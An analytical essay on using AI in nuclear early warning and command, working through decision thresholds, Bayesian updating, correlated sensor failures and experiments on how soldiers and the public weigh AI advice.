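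The two remaining uses are scoring an adversary's intent and recommending a nuclear option, and the case for excluding both is strong. Software could still gather evidence for and against a suspected intention, as long as it left analysts to weigh that evidence and did not reduce it to a single score. The practical objection is that staff under pressure will use whatever tools they have. CNN's sources described AI adoption in the military and intelligence agencies as decentralised, with systems and safety procedures that differ between organisations. If the exclusion applied only to NC3 software, an intelligence analyst could still ask a chatbot what Beijing is planning and send the answer up the chain in the usual format.

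## Setting thresholds for action and calculating what AI does to them

Even a permitted AI function needs a threshold for how strong its output must be before anyone acts on it. A warning system has three kinds of threshold. The software's alert setting is the signal strength at which it reports a possible missile. The duty officer's acceptance threshold is the degree of belief they need before they treat the report as true. The organisation has a threshold for each step it can take, from convening a conference to launching.

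Changing one of these thresholds can unintentionally shift the others. Suppose a contractor retrains the software and it begins to report fainter signals. If standing orders require crews to start the bombers' engines on any alert, as SAC's did before June 1980, crews will now start them on weaker evidence, even though the orders haven't changed.

All the inputs in the worked examples below are illustrative. The real ones are secret or, like the probability of a nuclear attack, unknown.

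### The cost of being wrong

Suppose an official believes with probability p that an attack is under way and must decide whether to take some step. C(false alarm) is how much worse things turn out if they take the step and there is no attack than if they had held back. C(miss) is how much worse things turn out if they hold back and the attack is real than if they had taken the step. On average, taking the step costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and holding back costs p × C(miss). The two are equal when p reaches

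p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Above that level of belief, holding back has the higher expected cost.

Comparing each mistake with the right choice matters most when the decision is whether to launch. Launching does not stop the incoming missiles, so most of the damage they do would happen either way. The loss from a missed launch is only what the state could have saved by launching in time, mainly the missiles in its silos. A mistaken launch causes a nuclear war that need not have happened. If a government judges a mistaken launch 1,000 times worse than a missed one, p* is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Earlier steps have much lower thresholds because they are easier to reverse.

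| Step | Cost of a mistaken step : cost of a missed one (illustrative) | Belief needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convene a conference | 1 : 500 | 0.2% |
| Start bomber engines | 1 : 100 | 1% |
| Disperse forces | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Launch | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |

The economist Daniel Ellsberg derived a formula of the same form at the RAND Corporation in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He used "critical risk" for how probable an American strike would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. It equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck. The numerator is the loss from acting on a false alarm, and the denominator is that loss plus the loss from waiting when an attack is coming. Ellsberg was analysing pre-emption rather than a response to warning, but the comparison is the same.

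In his formula, the threshold depends heavily on whether a state's weapons can survive an attack. If they can, the state loses little by waiting, so C(miss) approaches zero and the critical risk approaches certainty. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise recommends survivable forces as protection against false alarms. Vulnerable forces lower the threshold on both sides. Ellsberg warned that if American missiles were easy to destroy, a Soviet strike could seem a rational response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces. AI that makes an adversary's submarines or mobile missiles easier to find could therefore lower the adversary's threshold for launch, even if it had no connection to either side's warning system.

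### From an alert to a belief

Bayes's rule gives the probability of an attack after a signal as P(attack) × P(signal if attack) / P(signal). It gives the probability of no attack as P(no attack) × P(signal if no attack) / P(signal). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(signal) and leaves

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Odds are p/(1 − p), and the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

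If the base rate is 0.001, one in a thousand of the events that officers assess is a real attack. If the software flags 99% of real attacks and 1% of harmless events, its likelihood ratio is 99, and an alert raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 99:999, a probability of about 9%. In a million such events, the software would flag 990 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless events, so only 990 of its 10,980 alerts, again about 9%, would be real.

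If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001 and still caught 99% of attacks, one alert would raise belief in an attack to about 50%. Agahi describes how AI might help by comparing a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles and by recognising odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. Under the thresholds in the table, a single alert would then justify dispersing forces as well as starting engines, when before it justified only starting engines. That may be the right response to better evidence, but someone should decide it before the software goes into service.

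A second source that is as good as the original software and independent of it multiplies the odds by 99 again, raising belief to about 91%. A third such source raises the odds to 971 to 1, still below the 1,000 to 1 (about 99.9%) required for launching.

The base rate matters as much as the sensors. If only one event in a million is an attack, the same two independent alerts give a belief of about 1%. If the base rate is one in ten, as an official might suppose in a severe crisis, they give a belief of 99.9%, which just reaches the launch threshold. The risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, accept that the evidence for such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are imprecise.

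Officials judge the base rate largely from intelligence, so AI can raise their belief in an attack before any sensor has reported. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the original CNN story about the Chinese ship, that the false report circulated across the US military. Every command that read it could have shifted its view of China in the same wrong direction.

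Software can also have the wrong base rate built in. Developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because real positives are scarce. This builds in a base rate of one half, at which a likelihood ratio of 99 gives a belief of 99%. Unless developers correct for this, the software will report "99% confidence" about evidence that justifies only 9% when the true base rate is one in a thousand. If they do correct for it, an officer who discounts the figure because attacks are rare will count the base rate twice. A purchaser should require the supplier either to state the base rate behind any confidence figure or to report the likelihood ratio and let people apply the base rate themselves.

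The absence of a signal is also evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the weeks before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. If a working satellite system detects 99% of attacks and raises false alarms 1% of the time, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.99 and cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 99. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were right to give the quiet sensors so much weight. Petrov's radars could not yet have detected a missile, so their silence had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed his mind. Fusion software therefore needs data on when each sensor could have detected something, as well as what it detected.

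The formula for p* assumes that officials must either act or hold back, but they can often wait for more evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model includes the possibility of waiting. At each step, an analyst updates the probability of an attack, projects how the crisis will develop, and compares the value of further intelligence with the lead time the response needs. Waiting is worthwhile if a new signal could change the decision and would arrive before the option to act expires. AI that delivers the same evidence sooner can therefore help even if it makes no alert more accurate, provided officials use the time it saves for checking.

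### How early steps ease later ones

Steps that do little harm if the warning is false are reasonable on weak evidence, but they can change the next decision. An adversary who sees bombers dispersing may prepare to strike, which makes an attack more probable. If the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the probability of an attack after one alert is 50% instead of 9%, and after two independent alerts it is 99% instead of 91%.

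Other commands may also mistake the step for new evidence. In June 1980, false data from a faulty chip triggered a conference, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. An officer who became more worried on learning of the take-off would have been counting the same false data twice. AI that monitors the readiness of friendly forces as an indicator of danger could make this mistake automatically.

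Raising the alert level can also relax the standard of evidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar indications of an attack in calm periods but accept either one in a crisis. The looser rule gives leaders more time because they need not wait for the second sensor. But if the dropped sensor has a likelihood ratio of 99, leaders will be as confident of an attack as they would have been with both sensors only if the crisis has made the prior odds of an attack 99 times higher. Anyone who writes such a rule is assuming an increase of that size, whether or not they have calculated it.

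Barrett and colleagues also quote Blair's description of NORAD's method, which gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence and treated any two as enough for a high-confidence assessment. Tension with Moscow plus one false alarm could therefore have produced "high confidence". If the base rate of attack in a crisis is one in ten, a single alert raises the probability of attack to 92%, which may well justify calling the president but is far from enough to launch. In a crisis, NORAD would also treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. AI that diagnoses faulty equipment could help by finding an innocent cause for the outage.

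Designers should favour early steps that make later ones harder to justify, as some do. Once bombers are safely in the air, the state loses less by waiting. If dispersal reduces the harm from not launching during a real attack to a tenth, the launch threshold in the example rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. The best early steps protect forces without alarming the other side, and they lapse unless someone renews them.

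### When two sensors share one model

Dual phenomenology can break down if both sensors can fail in the same way. Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, warned of this in a 1987 analysis, which *Is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarises. Using one AI model to read both sensors creates a shared way of failing.

Sunlight on high clouds can produce a bright spot in the infrared, as it did in 1983. Radar would normally show nothing, because sunlight doesn't affect it. But if the model searches the radar noise where the satellite reported a detection, it may find a faint echo that it would otherwise have discarded, and report a radar detection. The display would then show two types of sensor in agreement, which formally satisfies the confirmation rule, even though the model reported the radar detection only because of the satellite's error.

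The channels can become linked even if no data passes between them. A model trained on the same simulated attacks for both sensors may misidentify attacks in the same way on each, or one bad software update may corrupt both outputs. If a false alert on one channel always comes with a false alert on the other, the second alert has a likelihood ratio of 1 and belief stays at 9%.

Much weaker links between channels still make their combined warning much less reliable. In the table below, each channel has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the partly linked channels each catch 99% of attacks, independently of one another.

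| Two alerts, base rate 0.001 | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief in an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 9,801 | 91% |
| One in ten of the first channel's false alarms also appears on the second | 980 | 50% |
| Half of them also appear on the second | 196 | 16% |
| All of them also appear on the second | 99 | 9% |

Uncertainty about the model's accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose its false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, and its errors on the two channels are otherwise unrelated. Two alerts then give a belief of only about 16%, because pairs of false alerts would be quite common at the higher rate. A new model's error rate is uncertain almost by definition, so its alerts should count for less than its average test score suggests.

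Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, see this problem in Chinese research on missile warning. Chinese researchers have favoured machine learning that merges data from several sensors into one assessment, which can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular sensor. Fusion reduces noise and keeps working when a sensor fails. Dual phenomenology gives up some of these advantages in exchange for separate confirmation. Richter and Tom suggest that separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or fused output that is only advisory, would be signs that China keeps dual phenomenology as a safeguard. They have found few such signs but stress that China's actual rules are secret.

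Buying the second algorithm from another company may help less than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations somewhat overstate the dependence between the models, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any defect. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), models may also agree more than expected simply because they all fail on hard questions.

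For an officer with two alerts on the screen, though, the reason for a shared failure makes no difference, because the alerts are not independent even if the cause is that sun glint is hard for every model. The reason matters to the designer, because different training data can fix a shared bias but cannot make a hard event easy. Language models answering forecasting questions are also very different from software that classifies infrared tracks, so the correlation is a reason to test for dependence, not an estimate of it. To show with 95% confidence that the second channel repeats fewer than one in a hundred of the first channel's false alarms, evaluators would need about 300 separate false alarms on the first channel with no match on the second.

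If an officer sees the AI's assessment before looking at the radar, the officer's judgement is no longer independent of the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate judgements from a person and an AI is more accurate than showing the person the AI's advice.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two properties that a false-alarm rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a detector tells attacks from non-attacks, and the criterion is how much evidence it requires before it reports one. The formulas are

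d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d' means better discrimination. A positive c means a reluctance to say "attack", and a negative c means a readiness to say it. With a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, z is 2.33 and −2.33, so d' is 4.65 and c is 0.

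Suppose a supplier promises to cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1%. Better software could raise d' to 5.42 and do this while still catching 99% of attacks. But the supplier could also leave d' at 4.65 and make the alert setting stricter, which would raise the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 6%. Officers' belief that an attack was under way after an alert would be close to 50% in both cases, so they could not tell from the alerts which change the supplier had made. Both changes would meet a contract that specifies only the false-alarm rate.

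Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that signal detection theory can describe a human, a machine or the two together on one scale. Its standard form classes every event as either signal or noise, which does not always fit nuclear warning. The 1995 rocket was real but harmless, and a single unauthorised missile would be an attack that few response plans suit. Parasuraman and colleagues developed a version in which an event can be a signal to some degree. A simpler fix for a designer is to define the signal separately for each step, for instance "any ballistic missile heading for our territory" for a conference and "a large deliberate attack" for launch.

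A criterion can move without any change in sensitivity. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people searching for rare targets raised more false alarms than a control group when they were falsely told they were doing badly, but the groups did not differ significantly in d', the measure of sensitivity. A warning crew might react the same way if its superiors have just criticised it for missing something.

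Machine alerts can also have this effect. *The message matters* (2024) found that people searching for rare cancers raised more false alarms when a computer aid indicated a cancer, whether it labelled the cancer "present" or only "likely". In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), incorrect prompts led to more false alarms, but people raised fewer when they requested the prompts than when the prompts appeared automatically. These were small experiments on images, with no adversary or chain of command. They make a similar shift in nuclear officers plausible but don't show how large it would be.

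The base rate in an experiment also limits how far its results generalise. The better of two alarm systems in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* had a d' of 2.6, and 90% of its alarms were correct because half the products that participants inspected were faulty. With a base rate of 0.001, fewer than 1% of the same system's alarms would be correct, so it would be reckless for a warning centre to trust the system as participants reasonably could in the laboratory.

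The machine's best alert setting depends on the person who watches it. Designers in many industries accept too many false positives to avoid missing something, according to *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025). In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an automated monitor and a person watching noisy, partly correlated channels. The person checks whatever the machine flags. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that adjusting it to the person's workload could bring large gains.

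The result is mathematical, but it fits a warning centre well. NORAD held almost seven routine missile display conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980. An officer who has to clear that many events cannot study each one closely. With a looser setting, the machine could flag more attacks while the hurried officer correctly confirmed fewer. A stricter setting would leave more time per alert but increase the risk from events that nobody sees. The right setting has to be found through trials with real crews, because it cannot be determined from the machine's own test scores.

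### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) presents a method for estimating the risk of the whole system under four launch policies, ranging from waiting for the first impact to launching on warning. For each policy, the method gives the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the state cannot respond. A reviewer could calculate both with and without a proposed AI tool to see whether the tool reduces one risk by increasing the other.

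Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia launches because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a failure, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The mean result was 0.02 per year and the median 0.009, with a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.07. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

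The range is wide because the data are poor. The false-alarm rates come from American conference counts for 1977 to 1983. For the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues started from a uniform prior, which treats every probability as equally likely, and knew of only one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket. Combining that prior with one case without a launch gives an average estimate of one in three, which depends mostly on the choice of prior. The absence of an accidental war over the 37 years they considered rules out only annual probabilities above about 0.08.

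The engineer Martin Hellman had put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year. His estimate provides only partly independent support, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probability from his work. Hellman argues that even an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude is useful, because it can distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one in a hundred million. That is fair, but such an estimate is too imprecise to show whether a software update has reduced the risk by 20%.

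When Barrett and colleagues reduced the rate of false alarms, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally, a result that bears directly on AI. This is partly due to their statistical method, in which fewer harmless alarms in the past allow a higher probability that the next one escalates. But the same effect could plausibly occur in reality, because officers who rarely see a false alarm get less practice in dismissing them and have better reason to believe each alert. By comparison, the median risk in the model fell by about two-thirds, from 0.009 to 0.003, when both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gave leaders more time.

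### Whether leaders should decide by formula

A president is unlikely to multiply odds during a missile attack conference. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while deciding, especially when they lack relevant experience, and that the framing of the options affects those preferences. Fear also raises people's estimates of risk, while anger lowers them. Unal and Cournoyer (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, likewise describe nuclear decisions as a mixture of reasoning, intuition, bias and noise. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI will amplify such blind spots and overload leaders with information.

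This evidence shows that leaders do not decide by formula, and there are good reasons to doubt that they should. Nobody can defend weighting a mistaken launch at 1,000 to 1 rather than 300 to 1, yet choosing the lower ratio lowers the threshold from 99.9% to 99.7%. An adversary who learned the exact rule could try to stay just below it, and Barrett and colleagues note that governments may deliberately keep their launch policies unclear. Most worryingly, a review of RAND's 1950s war games, cited by the National Academies, found that games using detached, quantitative language without moral judgement were more likely to end in nuclear use than games with emotional realism. Giving a frightened leader a probability and a threshold to compare it with might make launching easier.

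Critics had already told Ellsberg that such models are too simple. He conceded that his was at most "a machine for asking useful questions", but added that officials who rejected it then used cruder models without stating them. SAC's old rule about starting engines supports his point, because nobody had justified its threshold in these terms.

Written thresholds are therefore most useful in peacetime, for designing procedures and reviewing changes to them. For each step, a document can state which evidence is required, which sources count as independent, what would reverse the step and when it lapses. Staff can then recalculate whenever a supplier changes the software, and compare how crews behave in exercises with what the document requires. For the launch decision, falling short of the threshold should rule out a launch, but reaching it should never oblige a leader to order one.

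Most of this does not require agreement on the cost ratio. With the base rate of 0.001 used above, launching at 99.9% belief requires evidence about a million times more probable in an attack than without one, and launching at 99% requires evidence about a hundred thousand times more probable. Two alerts that passed through the same model cannot plausibly provide evidence that strong, so a rule against counting them as two sources is sound whichever threshold the government chooses.

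## Predicting how people will respond to AI advice

A threshold for action works only if the people applying it give the software's output roughly the weight it deserves. Designers can't observe how people weigh AI advice in nuclear command, because serious warnings are rare and most records are secret. They have to predict it from experiments with other people doing other tasks, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, a wrong AI warning more than tripled the share of participants who launched nuclear weapons. In another, wrong AI labels had no detectable effect on whether officer cadets opened fire. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what participants could check for themselves and in how errors were defined in each study.

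### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s, and much of the early work was on pilots. The bias takes two forms: commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss what the machine does not flag.

More reliable machines can make both errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that people stop checking a machine that is almost always right because they rarely find mistakes.

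A more accurate aid can still be safer when its users catch a smaller share of its errors, but designers will overestimate the improvement if they assume that share stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one aid is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors, while a better aid is wrong 1% of the time and its users catch only 30%. Uncaught errors fall from 2% of cases to 0.7%. A designer who assumed that users would still catch 80% would have predicted 0.2%, less than a third of the correct figure.

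Warning software's good record also comes from filtering out noise in peacetime, so an officer could infer very little from ten years of correct classifications about how it would classify a real attack or a new kind of false alarm.

Recent military experiments mostly test commission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omission errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer. This is a serious gap because warning centre screens normally show no alerts.

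### The West Point experiment

The most useful recent evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory course to take part, in return for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

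Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, the last five with one identifying feature completely hidden. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

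| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of switching to AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
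| Reported "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% and 23%, without explaining the difference. The gap between the groups is similar either way.)

The figures to use for forecasting are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The better-known figures of 3.9% and 9.0% include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have been misled. Even 8.3% slightly underestimates how often cadets gave up a correct answer, because it includes rounds in which the wrong advice matched the cadet's own mistake.

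The public's 18.2% is also hard to interpret, because their 52% score in practice is about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a source that may be competent, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The cadets knew the task better and had more reason to keep their answers. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found the difference, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of how much someone is guessing.

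The figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the 44.4% for cadets is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, including those where they already agreed with it. The advice was right in roughly half of those rounds, or about 258. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. It is far more likely that in most of the 229 rounds cadets had already given the right answer and kept it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often cadets distrust correct advice.

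Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, people who knew more about AI, or trusted it less, were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and having chosen a military career, and the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

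A little knowledge of AI may even increase reliance on it. Across the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to AI advice more often as their background in AI rose to about the average, and less often beyond that. They also switched more on harder rounds and less if they had done well during practice. As a rough guide, designers can expect reliance to be highest when the judgement is hard and the people making it have some exposure to AI but have had little success at the task on their own.

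### Soldiers who distrusted the software

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

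This comparison shows which source soldiers preferred, but not whether they trusted either source as much as its accuracy warranted. If human intelligence officers are often wrong about a certain kind of target, soldiers could trust the AI less than they trust the officers and still approve too many of the strikes it recommends. The disappearing gap is ambiguous for the same reason, since detail can make people more willing to approve a recommendation whether or not it is sound.

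A commenter on Schneier's post objected that people may behave differently when researchers are watching, and contrasted the result with reports that operators in Gaza approved AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the outcomes reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, individual caution gave little protection, because the organisation had already decided how much evidence was enough, as SAC had with its old standing order on alerting the bombers.

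Australian officer cadets appear to have ignored software-style labels when deciding whether to shoot someone in a video. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets 12 short videos each and asked them to decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some videos had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference.

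The experimenters had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The most precise estimate is consistent with correct labels having raised the odds of a good decision by half or cut them by a third. The closest nuclear parallel is an officer who has the direct sensor feed as well as the software's assessment, which is a very different position from having only the assessment.

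More senior officers also express conditional trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, maximum precision raised it by 0.11, and the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." These are opinions about hypothetical systems in a conventional war, and an officer who says this may still accept a particular AI assessment when tired.

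### A crisis like Petrov's

One small survey experiment, done for an undergraduate thesis, comes much closer to a nuclear decision. In it, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

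In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest high risk. Two groups also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment, which put the probability of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people for whom the AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 9.1% of those who had earlier seen it give a clearly unreasonable warning and 8.8% of those who had no AI.

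These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on a few people's decisions. With groups that small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and nothing was at stake for them. No group received the same advice from a human, so the effect could be deference to any adviser who has been right four times in a row.

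The experiment still matters to designers because the AI's assessment supposedly came from the same 25 indicators that participants had. People who raised their estimates were adding a second opinion on the same evidence, and four good calls by the AI were enough to make some of them prefer its reading to their own.

Participants were also willing to launch at low levels of belief, typically striking once they put the probability of a North Korean attack above about 61%. A first strike might prevent the attack, which justifies a lower threshold than launching after warning, but at 61% there is still a two-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war when no attack was coming.

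Some version of letting officers see the AI fail probably belongs in training, as it looks like a simple remedy for over-reliance. But the experiment tested it only in a case where the AI was wrong. People who had seen a failure might also have ignored a correct warning, or a correct assessment that an alarming display was false. Trainers who want officers' trust to match the AI's reliability have to test them on cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

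### How advice changes reasoning

**Anchoring** is the tendency for a number to influence later estimates, even when it carries no information. In the North Korean experiment, people who had seen the AI perform well moved their estimates towards its figure of 67%. Those who had seen it fail were given the same figure but did not change their estimates significantly. Anchoring alone should have affected them too, so trust in the source explains the result better.

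The West Point design probably reduced anchoring, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice. In a warning centre, the software's assessment often comes first. The cadets' 8.3% may therefore be too low for an officer who has not yet formed a view when the alert appears.

**A narrower search for evidence** is the oldest explanation. Psychologists defined automation bias partly as using a machine's cue instead of looking for information. The most obvious evidence is omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, but these were documented mainly in older civilian research. None of the recent military experiments measured search directly. They gave participants a fixed set of information and recorded a decision, whereas a duty officer can phone someone or open another display. A simulator that logged which feeds officers opened before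 and after an AI assessment could test fairly easily whether their search narrows.

**Borrowed confidence** means feeling sure because the machine's advice seems certain. The cadets provide only indirect evidence of it, because nobody asked them how certain they felt after seeing the advice. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as good calibration. It is ordinarily sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, since the advice was right or wrong at random either way. If a supplier claims extensive testing on the strength of tests that don't resemble an attack, well-trained officers may be the most likely to act on that claim.

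**Diffused responsibility** has the least direct support. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people find a harmful decision easier because they can share the blame with the machine, but their experiment found no effect of the labels on decisions. The Israeli results also count against the idea, because soldiers were less willing to accept the software's recommendations when many civilians would die, and moral buffering should have made them more willing. Lushenko found slightly more trust in AI among officers who favoured congressional approval for its use, and suggests that such approval may shield commanders from blame, but the association is statistically weak.

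Researchers can study this in the laboratory. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) examined the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions, with a game in which people inflate a virtual balloon that may burst. In one version, a warning appeared in 80%, 50% or 20% of trials. The game could be adapted to study missed warnings, but it involves no risk of death and no superior who assigns blame, so its results can only suggest how responsibility would work in a command post.

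### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Writers have used the case to illustrate both automation bias and its opposite.

Kahn and colleagues, citing CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, present the incident as algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Popular accounts often give the reverse version, in which the system marked the aircraft as a probable enemy and nobody in the crew would challenge it.

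The Navy's investigation supports neither version fully. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code. This is strong evidence that the sensor data was right and the crew's reports were wrong. But accurate altitude and transponder data do not clearly identify an aircraft as an airliner, so it goes too far to say that the crew overruled a correct identification. The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and its crew had been warned about Iranian fighters. The crew may have misread or misheard the data because they expected an attack, without ever deciding whether to trust the machine.

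For a nuclear process, the case is useful mainly as a warning against misclassifying errors. An officer can reach the wrong answer when the software is right without having rejected its advice. Training in when to trust AI would not help someone who had misread the altitude.

### Whether AI advice makes people more escalatory

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may systematically push decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force and by creating an illusion of certainty in inherently uncertain crises. It draws on behavioural theory and on reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. The North Korean experiment comes closest to testing this argument directly, and it did produce more launches.

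By contrast, the West Point cadets mostly kept their answers, the Australians seem to have ignored the labels, and the Israelis were more reluctant to strike on the software's recommendation. The tasks differed as much as the people did, so these results don't establish that professionals resist AI and amateurs don't. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and reassuring findings call for the same caution. Cadets can check the AI's answer by comparing a wing shape with a guide, but a president listening to a briefing has no such independent check.

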